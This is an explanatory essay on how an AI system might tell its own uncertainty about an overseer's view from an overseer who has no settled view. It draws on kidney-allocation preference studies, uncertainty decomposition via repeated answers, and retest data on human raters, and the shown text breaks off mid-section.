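# Telling an AI's ignorance of its overseer's view from an overseer who has no settled view

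## Two reasons an AI can be unsure what its overseer would say

In AI safety, the overseer of an AI system is the human whose judgment should guide what the system does, such as a doctor who uses a tool to rank patients, a programmer who supervises a coding agent, or an annotator whose ratings train a chatbot. The system can ask the overseer and wait for an answer, or it can predict what the overseer would say and act on the prediction. The prediction can be uncertain either because the AI does not know the overseer's view or because the overseer has no settled view to discover.

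Kidney allocation is a good example because several research groups have studied it with real people. Donated kidneys are scarce and often suit more than one patient, so somebody has to choose who gets them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should get the only kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 20. A has waited five years and B three. A has an elderly dependent and B has none. After the transplant, A could work 20 hours a week and B could work 40. A is underweight and B is obese. Suppose an overseer has to choose between these two patients and an AI has to predict the choice. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, so an AI with data on how people in general answer, but none on this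 overseer, would give each patient a probability of roughly 50%.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, so they are only a loose stand-in for a doctor in charge of an allocation tool. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, came a little closer to the overseer's position by asking people to imagine that they were also recommending policy for future allocations.

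For a single kidney, asking the overseer is plainly better than predicting the answer, but there are too many possible questions to ask them all. The patient features in the larger of the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues allow 5.76 million different comparisons, and the most diligent participants answered 600. Anything that covers the rest has to extrapolate. Asking also takes the overseer's time and holds up the work, and people who face too many questions stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports this problem with a programming agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, people caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures show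 why a system's builders might want it to ask less, though they are the company's own and were published in support of a product change. That change is also only loosely comparable to the kidney case, because an automated check now blocks risky actions without trying to guess what a particular user would have said.

### The same 50% for two different overseers

An AI is predicting whether each of two overseers would favour patient A or patient B. The firm overseer has favoured the same patient for years and would say so on any day, but the AI has never seen this person judge a similar case. The wavering overseer would say A one day and B the next, and the AI knows this person's habits very well. The AI puts 50% on A for both, because it doesn't know the firm overseer's view and the wavering overseer has no settled view.

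The arithmetic is short. Let θ be the chance that the overseer answers A when asked. For the firm overseer, θ is either 1 or 0, and the AI gives each possibility half its credence:

P(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

For the wavering overseer the AI knows that θ is ½, so P(A) = ½ again. The prediction is an average over the values of θ that the AI thinks possible, and an average carries no record of how far apart those values were. Hearing one answer does not expose the difference either, since the AI gave that answer the same 50% in both cases. (A longer run of answers can, on certain statistical assumptions, split the uncertainty into its two parts.)

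Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be at 50% on both, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. An AI's ignorance of how its overseer answers is epistemic, because more evidence about the overseer would reduce it. Answer variability is aleatoric, because it is the variation in the overseer's own answers that remains even when the AI knows their answering pattern perfectly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction may not matter to an agent that must guess immediately. It does matter to an agent that can refuse, delay the decision or collect information,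 such as an AI that can query its overseer.

Answer variability alone does not show whether the overseer has a view. A settled view is an answer the overseer would give again on another day and under any fair wording, with the relevant facts unchanged. A wording is fair if it leaves the options and facts unchanged and does not favour one option. The answer need not be one of the two on offer, so "either would do" can be a settled view even if the form only has boxes for A and B. A question is unsettled if the overseer has no settled view on it, whatever they answer when asked.

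### Five causes of a varying answer

An overseer who says A on Monday and B on Tuesday has shown little more than that their answer varies. The variation could have at least five causes.

The most mundane explanation is a slip, where the overseer favours A but mixes up the columns and clicks on B. In their larger experiment, Boerstler and colleagues showed a window after each choice that named the chosen patient and let participants go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any of the repeated pairs, so wrong clicks are unlikely to explain much of the variation. Inattention is harder to catch, because a participant who had only skimmed the table would have confirmed the choice just as readily. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the human ratings behind RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the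 usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments). One annotator scored the same worthless reply, which only repeated the user's prompt, 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 suggests that the annotator had not read the reply carefully that time. But Ghafouri and colleagues do not think inattention accounts for almost all of the inconsistency, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

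A real change of mind can look the same from outside. The overseer thinks longer about what waiting does to people, moves from B to A, and stays there. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) want an AI to follow changes of this kind and ignore those that come from tiredness. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, they put kidney allocation choices to more than 400 people over several sessions, and their data show how hard it is to tell the two apart. Some participants relied on fewer and fewer patient features as the sessions went on, which would happen if they were tired, but also if they were discovering with practice which features they actually cared about.

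Or the overseer may be indifferent: having weighed the two patients, they find them level and pick one because the form demands it. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person can choose differently each time while the underlying way of deciding never changes. (They add that the patients are not indifferent, so a tool that helps to allocate kidneys still has to know when its overseer is.)

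Then there is the close call, in which the overseer leans slightly towards A and small disturbances sometimes tip the answer. Both kidney studies model this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. Each patient feature gets a weight, each patient gets the weighted sum of their features, and the difference d between the two sums fixes the chance of choosing A:

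P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The chance that the overseer names A is 50% when d = 0, about 60% when d = 0.4, and about 88% when d = 2. At d = 0.4, the overseer will name B about four times in ten despite leaning towards A throughout.

Finally, the overseer may have no view at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone with no opinion gives to satisfy the questioner. Ghafouri and colleagues classify one annotator's ratings of a routine greeting this way. The annotator rated the same "Hello" with the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to imagine what opinion those numbers could have expressed. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The overseer's answers about the kidneys seem more likely to be constructed preferences, because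 there is plenty to have an opinion about. The overseer favors B if the years gained come to mind and A if the waiting time does. Each answer is sincere and carries some information about what the overseer cares about, but the overseer held neither preference before being asked.

Only this last overseer faces an unsettled question in the strict sense. The one who slipped had a settled view but failed to express it. The one who changed their mind had a settled view on Monday and a different one by the end of the week. The indifferent overseer's settled view is "either", and the view of the one with the close call is "A, by a little". The close call is the hardest to distinguish from an unsettled question, since a lean so slight that any change of wording reverses it is hard to tell from no lean at all. The scoring formula doesn't help, because it fits a d near zero both to an indifferent overseer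 and to one who makes up a new answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same criticism of all models that treat varying choices as a weak preference plus noise, because such models attribute a preference even to someone who has none.

Observing more choices does not necessarily resolve this. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study drew on many patient features in every session and kept giving different answers. Their preferences may not yet have been well formed, or they may just have liked to think each case through afresh. Their choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that deciding between them requires evidence about people's reasons. Boerstler and colleagues describe a simple case of the same problem, in which a doctor wants to share resources equally between hospitals one day and to treat as many patients as possible the next, though nothing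 relevant has changed. They write that we would not know which policy the doctor prefers, "if either".

### Predictable is not the same as settled

An AI could predict its overseer's every answer and the overseer could still have no settled view. Suppose the AI has a perfect simulator that takes the wording of the question, the order of the facts, the time of day and the overseer's mood, and returns exactly what the overseer would say. On the kidney question, it might return A whenever the sheet opens with waiting time and B whenever the sheet opens with years gained, except after a bad night, when it returns whichever patient comes first. The simulator reduces both the AI's ignorance and the answer variability to zero, because nothing is left to vary once wording and mood are known, but the overseer is as undecided as before.

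Let f(w, m) be the overseer's answer under wording w and in mood m. Apart from slips and ties, the overseer has a settled view only if f gives the same answer for every fair wording and every ordinary mood. The simulator predicts f(w, m) correctly for every w and m, whether or not the overseer has a settled view.

The amount of variability therefore depends on what the AI can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate when a second is added, so the uncertainty is irreducible only with the first feature alone. Wording and mood are extra features in this sense, and observing them can let the AI predict an overseer who still has no settled view. Conversely, the firm overseer whom the AI has never met has a settled view, but the AI can't predict it better than chance.

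The simulator would still be worth having, because someone could run it through a thousand wordings and moods to see whether the answer holds. If it doesn't, the output won't show why. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an agent that already predicts a human's behaviour perfectly, and asks whether it can work out what the human wants. The paper treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person gets from wants to actions, mistakes included), and the agent sees only the behaviour. It proves that for any behaviour and any R, some p produces that behaviour from that R, so behaviour alone can't rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants. The overseer who follows the order of the sheet might want A to live and get confused when years gained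 come first. They might instead want B to live and get confused in the opposite cases, or they might want nothing in particular and go by habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. Absurd pairs of wants and planner, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, are among the simplest available, and any sensible account of someone's wants has a similarly simple counterpart with every want reversed. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information, showing that the pair contains strictly more information than the behaviour does. An assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake closes the gap, but observation alone does not provide one.

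The definition of a settled view assumes that answers which stay the same when the day and wording change represent the overseer's view better than answers which don't. This seems reasonable, but it can mislead. An overseer who always takes "who should get the kidney" to mean "who would get it under hospital rules" will pass every test of consistency while answering a different question from the one asked. The assumption also leaves open whether an overseer who fails the tests has a hidden answer that longer reflection would bring out, which is disputed.

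### Four signs

Nobody has a perfect simulator of an overseer. An AI or its builders can observe mostly four signs, and each sign can come from more than one of the five causes. Retest instability is how often one person answers the same question differently on different occasions. A framing effect is a change of answer caused by wording or order that leaves the content of the question the same. Hesitation is a long pause before the answer, which might be expected when an overseer has to work the answer out on the spot. Low confidence is the overseer's own report of being unsure about the answer they just gave.

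## What the overseer's answers can reveal in principle

The AI cannot tell from one answer whether it has the firm overseer or the wavering one, but a second answer to the same question can help. The firm overseer will repeat the first answer, while the wavering overseer will contradict it half the time. Since 2024, several groups of machine-learning researchers have built training methods on this observation and proved guarantees for them. The proofs assume that the two answers are independent, which is plausible when two strangers label the same photograph but doubtful when one person answers the same question twice.

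### Two answers split the uncertainty

Score an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as 0, and let θ again be the overseer's chance of answering A. If the AI's average value for θ is p, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5. This total divides into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

E is the average over the values of θ that the AI considers possible. E[θ(1 − θ)], the average variance of an answer at a fixed θ, measures how much the overseer's answers vary. Var(θ), the variance across the possible values of θ, measures the AI's ignorance.

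Most real overseers probably fall between firm and wavering. Suppose a leaning overseer names the same patient nine times out of ten, but the AI doesn't know which patient, so θ is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The variance within each value of θ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both values lie 0.4 from their average of 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16.

| Overseer | Possible values of θ | Variance within θ | Variance between values of θ | Two answers agree | Information from one answer |
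|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 1 bit |
| Wavering | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Leaning | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 82% | 0.53 bits |

Even putting thousands of such questions to the overseer once each doesn't separate the three rows, because about half of the answers would be A in every case. Two independent answers to one question are both A with probability θ² and both B with probability (1 − θ)², so

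P(agree) = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The rate of disagreement is twice the variance within θ. For the leaning overseer, the chance of agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The last column of the table shows the same split in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even chance between A and B is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the AI knew that θ was 0.9, it would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each answer. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much the AI learns about θ from one answer, on average. Some deferring agents use this quantity to choose their queries. The AI learns everything about θ from the firm overseer's first answer and nothing from the wavering overseer's.

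*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that variance is the appropriate measure when wrong predictions carry a squared-error penalty, and entropy when the penalty is logarithmic. The paper also warns that the entropy formula can badly misjudge how much uncertainty more data would remove, because it relies on the model's current beliefs. The variance formula has the same problem. An AI that was wrongly certain that θ = 0.5 would compute zero ignorance about an overseer who had favoured patient A for years.

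The AI's beliefs about θ therefore need to be checked, and ordinary training doesn't do this. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains why, citing a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues. Training rewards a model for predictions that fit the answers it sees, but nobody sees θ itself, so it can't teach the model to report its uncertainty about θ faithfully.

### Letting a model see the first answer

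In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) get around this by collecting two answers to every question. They train a model to predict the first answer from the question alone, and then the second from the question and the first answer. They call this use of the first answer "cheating", like a student peeking at someone else's exam paper. A student who knows the material gains nothing from peeking, so the size of the gain shows how much the student didn't know.

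For the firm overseer, seeing that the first answer was A raises the prediction for the second from 50% to 100%. For the wavering overseer it stays at 50%, and for the leaning overseer it rises to 82%. The method multiplies the original prediction by the gain:

estimated ignorance = P(A) × [P(A, given a first answer of A) − P(A)]

This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the firm overseer, 0 for the wavering one and 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 for the leaning one. These are the variances between values of θ in the table.

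After training, the builders can present the model's own guess to it as an expert's answer and measure how much its prediction changes, without collecting more human answers. An AI trained this way could estimate its ignorance on a new question without first asking the overseer.

One of the paper's demonstrations uses a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π. There are many true things to say about a digit (that it is even, or how to spell it), so any one sentence is improbable even when the model has learned the digit. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and feeding back its own guess about how to spell it made the same sentence roughly ten times more probable. The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight. When a sampling error produced a false first statement about that digit, the second statement wasn't based on the mistake.

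A predictor is calibrated if, among the questions where it puts 70% on A, the answer is A 70% of the time. Second-order calibration requires the predictor to report correctly both the average answer rate and how far the true rates spread around it. Johnson and colleagues prove that any model calibrated at predicting pairs of answers gives a second-order calibrated predictor, and that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one such pair model. With two options, this works because the chance of two A's is E[θ²], and subtracting p² from it leaves Var(θ). The proof assumes nothing about how the experts arrive at their answers except that they do so independently.

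The result comes with error bounds, but they are loose. If a calibrated model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads and reports a variance of at most ε between their true rates, then at least 95% of those coins must have a true rate within √(ε/0.05) of 50%. For that range to be within ten percentage points of 50%, the reported variance must be 0.0005 or less.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by at least 50 people. That many labels give fairly accurate estimates of the true label rates, so a model's estimate of its own error can be compared with its actual error. The best model trained on pairs estimated an average squared error of 0.054 (summed over the ten possible labels), and the actual figure was 0.052. A common alternative is to train several models separately and use their disagreement as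 a measure of ignorance. Eight such models gave an estimate of 0.014, when their actual error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding extra classes. The estimate from pairs rose to 0.153, against an actual error of 0.150. The estimate from the eight models stayed at 0.014, although their actual error rose to 0.148.

These numbers are impressive, but labelling photographs of trucks and cats is very different from choosing between kidney patients. Another experiment is closer to the case of the firm overseer. Experts in a simulated world walk to a goal near a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe, and they always know which part. The model learns to imitate them but sees the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch is hidden, a model trained by plain imitation would cross the lake at random. The pair-trained model gives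 a high estimate of its own ignorance about what the experts would do, and a filter based on this estimate rejects the crossings and keeps the paths around the lake.

### More than two answers per question

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two answers to any number, k. Its running example is a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans with this prediction might all be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly on each. Or half might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half of the opinions are "cast" in both cases. With two, the ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of opinions equally often, while the clear scans produce only matching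 pairs.

One simple method starts with an ordinary trained model and groups together the cases for which it makes similar predictions. The builders then sample cases from every group and collect k answers for each sampled case. The model reports the whole collection of answer rates found in a group instead of a single probability.

With k answers per case, the method recovers the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, so two answers are enough for the variance split. The entropy split needs more, and the number grows roughly as (1/ε)^1.4 for an error of ε. Recovering the full distribution of θ takes even more. For questions with two options, the bound on the error shrinks as 1/√k, so bringing it down to 0.1 takes a hundred answers per case.

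Asking each question twice may not reveal whether an overseer has unsettled questions. Suppose an overseer answers many questions twice and agrees with themselves 82% of the time. They might lean 90 to 10 on every question. Or they might be firm on 64% of the questions (for A on half of those and for B on the other half) and choose at random, with even odds, on the remaining 36%, since 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Only the second overseer has questions on which they lean neither way, but the variance split is the same for both, and no number of pairs can tell them apart. In this symmetrical example, three answers per question can't either, because all three match 73% of the time in both cases. With four answers per question, all four match 65.6% of the time for the first overseer and 68.5% for the second.

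Ahdritz and colleagues also ran their method on CIFAR-10H. The estimates of how much the annotators disagreed grew more accurate as k rose, and going beyond two clearly helped. The pictures that the model marked as mostly its own ignorance were close crops or taken from unusual angles, and people identify them easily. Those it marked as mostly human disagreement were largely blurry or ambiguous, but a few that look unambiguous, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, had also divided the annotators.

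The method needs many answers. For a two-option question answered twice per case, the paper's formula gives about 1,000 cases per group as enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, but the most diligent participants in the kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues answered only 600 questions in total.

Checking a finished model also takes many pairs of answers. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study how accurately n pairs can measure the error in a model's reported average and spread. After they add a little random noise to the model's reports, the uncertainty in this measurement shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can make it shrink faster. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes about four times as many pairs. Builders can also use the same pairs to correct a trained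 model's reports without retraining it.

A check that uses single answers can miss the mistake. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a property called "epistemic calibration" for models that report a range of possible values for θ. It requires that, among cases with the same reported range, the share of A answers equal the average of that range. An AI that wrongly reported that the wavering overseer's θ was either 0 or 1, with equal probability, would pass, because the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5 and the wavering overseer says A half the time. Hoarau proves that in a model with this property, the reported spread adds no information about the answer once we know the average. We need a second answer to show that the spread is wrong.

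### From many cases to one overseer

All the guarantees from pairs and larger sets of answers hold on average over cases that the AI can't tell apart. For the overseer who is firm on 64% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest, an AI that can't distinguish the two kinds of question will report a variance of 0.16 in θ for every question. That figure is correct for the questions as a group, but it doesn't show whether the overseer has a view on any particular one.

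Asking the particular question twice doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the AI considers it equally likely that the overseer is firm or wavering. If the two answers differ, the overseer isn't firm, barring a slip. If they match, the odds that the overseer is firm rise only to 2 to 1, because a firm overseer always repeats an answer and a wavering one does so half the time. Each further matching answer doubles the odds, so the overseer would have to give the same answer eight times before they passed 100 to 1. Few overseers would tolerate that much repetition.

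To measure one overseer's instability, both answers in a pair must also come from that overseer, and the AI must know whose answers they are. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two random experts, and Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a second doctor, but pairs collected this way measure how much people disagree with each other. Participants split almost evenly over the two kidney patients, so two of them picked at random would agree about 50% of the time, whether every participant had a fixed view or tossed a coin. A model trained on such pairs would correctly treat the variation as irreducible when predicting a randomly chosen stranger's answer. For a particular overseer, much of that variation might come from the AI's ignorance, which it could reduce by getting to know that person.

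But when the same person answers twice, the second answer may not be independent of the first. In the extreme case, it is a copy. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove that if builders have only one answer per case and train on two copies of it as a pair, the supposed measure of ignorance equals the total uncertainty. In a small simulation, they placed most of the noise in the middle of the data. A model trained on real pairs reported ignorance mainly outside the range of its training data, while a model trained on copies reported a peak of ignorance where the noise was. Their paper deals with numerical predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for a choice between two patients. Copied answers always agree, so the wavering overseer would appear to have a completely settled view.

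An overseer who remembers what they said last time gives something between a copy and a fresh answer. Suppose that an overseer with no view repeats the remembered answer with probability m, perhaps to seem consistent, and otherwise picks at random. They will agree with themselves with probability m + (1 − m)/2. If m is 0.64, the agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.18 = 82%, the same as for the leaning overseer. The AI would then compute an ignorance of 0.16 and an answer variability of 0.09, when the correct figures are 0 and 0.25. It would conclude that the overseer leans strongly towards one patient and that it has yet to learn which, though there is no lean to learn. In general, memory of this kind changes the estimate to

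estimated ignorance = Var(θ) + m × E[θ(1 − θ)]

When m is 1, this is the total uncertainty that Foglia and colleagues found with copied answers.

Some failures of independence are easy to notice. Independent answers agree at least half the time on average, because θ² + (1 − θ)² is never below one half. An overseer who deliberately alternated between the two kinds of patient, to be fair to both, would have a lower agreement rate than that. Memory raises the agreement rate, but independent answers can produce the same higher rates, so builders can't detect its effect from the pairs alone. They can avoid the problem when the answers come from another AI model, which they can run afresh each time. They can't reset a person's memory, but they can wait longer before asking again, although this also gives the overseer more time for a real change of mind.

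Mood and the way a question is presented can also make an overseer's view look more settled than it is. An overseer whose answer depends on how they slept will probably repeat it ten minutes later but may not repeat it next week, so θ can be close to 0 or 1 when measured within one session and near 0.5 when measured across weeks. If the overseer favours whichever patient comes first on the sheet, using the same sheet twice will produce perfect agreement.

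Even if none of this goes wrong and the AI learns from many independent answers that θ is 0.5, it still doesn't know why. Inattention, indifference and constructed preferences can all give a θ of 0.5, and a close call can give a θ so near 0.5 that it would take thousands of answers to detect the lean. Occasional slips leave θ nearer to 0 or 1, but they are no easier to identify. An overseer who always favours A but clicks on the wrong patient one time in ten has a θ of 0.9, the same as the leaning overseer.

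A change of mind leaves a trace in the dates of the answers. If the overseer said A all through January and B all through February, half of the answers are A, but any two answers agree exactly when they come from the same month. A method that treats θ as fixed ignores the dates, but an AI that kept them could detect the change. Inattention, indifference and constructed preferences need not leave any such trace, and more answers to the same question, with the same wording and the same two options, would not help the AI tell them apart.

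## Asking the same person the same question again

In retest studies, the same person answers the same question on different days. These studies are the most direct way to find out how closely real people resemble the firm overseer, who always repeats an answer, or the wavering one, whose answers are as random as a coin toss.

Boerstler and colleagues ran two of these studies with their kidney patients. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy, so that nearly everyone would favour the same patient, and three to divide people. They swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features between showings to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the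 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. Someone who picked A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. In the second study, average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the divisive ones. In the first study, which described patients by four features instead of five, it was between 90% and 95% on the pairs meant to be divisive, although only one of those pairs actually split the participants.

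The 86.4% is for the pair in which B would gain 20 years of life and A only 10. Participants as a group split almost evenly between these two patients, but most individuals usually gave the same answer when asked again.

### What 86% stability means

The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin for every answer would usually score higher, because the measure counts the more frequent answer and ten tosses seldom split evenly. The number of heads differs from five by 1.23 on average, so the average score is (5 + 1.23)/10, or about 62%. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, up to 20 times in all, and the average for 20 tosses is about 59%. The participants' 86.4% is therefore about a third of the way from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

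Participants also varied widely around this average. On this same pair, more than a quarter chose the same patient every time, while about 15% scored below 70%. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score below 70% nearly nine times in ten, so the answers of that 15% look much like coin tosses. Most of the others usually chose the same patient but occasionally switched. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

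A stability score is also higher than the chance that two answers match. If someone picked A eight times and B twice, their stability is 80%, but only 29 of the 45 ways to choose two of their answers give a match, or 64%. For the evenly split pair, two answers from one participant would disagree about one time in five, a rough estimate based on the average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report.

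That puts the kidney choices near the top of the range for another kind of moral question, the sacrificial dilemma, which asks whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), participants judged the same acts in such dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Between 8% and 20% of them switched between "should" and "should not", according to Boerstler and colleagues. A blog summary, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that the dilemmas' retest correlations did not stand out from those of other moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. It adds that the researchers tested three possible explanations for the instability and found no evidence for any of them.

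### Which answers change

If inattention caused most of the changes, dropping the fastest answers should make people look more stable. But when Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that had taken at least nine seconds, average stability over all six repeated pairs was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% when they included every answer. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, and participants were still 99% stable.

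Answers that went against a person's usual choice were slower. For the evenly split pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Either close calls or making up a view on the spot could produce this pattern. But the comparison pools different people, and the unsteady participants, who supply most of the unusual answers, may be slower in general. Across participants, slower people were only slightly less stable (a correlation of −0.16).

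The best predictor of whether participants gave the same answer again was how close the two patients were in the participant's own scoring. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. On the divisive pairs, participants' answers were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. This is somewhat circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs also helped set the weights.

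Keswani and colleagues avoided the circularity by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. Their study was also much larger. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each patient was described by eight features. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, ranging from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where the features split four against four.

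On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone tossing a coin would have done so only 34% to 38% of the time, because each person saw a pair between six and ten times. The 20% is therefore more than halfway to coin-tossing. Stability was again lower for pairs that were difficult according to the fitted weights, for people who drew on many features, and for people who took longer. The link with time was modest, with stability about 8 percentage points lower at a participant's slowest response than at their fastest.

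Keswani and colleagues take these associations as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. The link with difficulty seems to be weak support for that, because random noise would also change people's answers more often on close calls than on clear ones. The link doesn't show that the unstable answers were close calls either, because the scoring formula also rates every pair as difficult for someone who answers at random.

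### The people whose ratings train chatbots

The kidney participants were laypeople deciding about fictional patients. Annotators who rate chatbot replies are closer to the overseer's position, because developers train AI systems on ratings like theirs. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of ratings in which the same annotator had scored replies to nearly the same prompt, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In an appendix that applies the same similarity cut-off to a far larger pool of pairs, the share is 55%.

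Neither figure shows how consistently annotators rated identical text, because in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the text differed. In nearly all of those 71, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's reply was different, and a different reply may deserve a different score. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The two scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

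They sorted the 44 cases into four types. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, such as scores of 89 and 15 for the same accurate answer to a question about burying a geocache. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one, an annotator gave scores of 90 and 59 to a chatbot's agreement to change the subject from slavery, which could seem tactful or evasive. Four were "measurement artifacts", where the annotator had apparently misread the reply or misunderstood the task. The last was a genuine but still unformed view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

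The researchers sorted the cases by judgment, not from the scores alone, after coding each one for the kind of content, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, came out as non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues count this as evidence for their categories. But they had decided beforehand that greetings give people little to have a preference about, so this result was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they leave out an annotator who has no opinion but gives every greeting a 50. The 25 non-attitudes therefore don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

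Their best-known result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of the prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that annotator's ratings. This method would count a careful annotator as inconsistent for giving very different scores to a mild and a graphic request on the same theme.

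The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the choice of whom to keep affects the ratings. In a simulation with panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. These changes don't show which half was closer to what people think. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve an AI trained on the ratings.

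They also describe a cheap way to collect proper retests. A developer could repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For five annotators who rate 2,000 items each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which would catch someone who answers at random but give only a rough idea of anyone else's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such repeats cannot separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

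People can be far steadier than this when they know the rules of a task well. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on a single expert who corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents while building an automatic parser. The documents are full of set phrases, so the same words came up again weeks or months later, when the expert had no record of the earlier decision. The two decisions agreed between 99% and 100% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound, because consistency is easiest on repeated phrases. The parser may also have suggested the same analysis each time and the expert accepted it. Still, correcting a machine's output is much closer to an overseer's work than choosing between fictional patients, and the result suggests that only some questions produce large retest instability.

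### Unreliable answers or changed views

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Philip Converse's 1964 study of American public opinion found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time. This suggested that many respondents had no stable attitude to report.

A weak correlation between two interviews could also mean that people had firm views and changed them. A third interview can distinguish the two explanations. If people's views stay the same but their answers are unreliable, the first and third answers should agree as often as the first and second. If views change a little between interviews, agreement should fall as the gap grows. The sociologist David Heise turned this into a formula in 1969.

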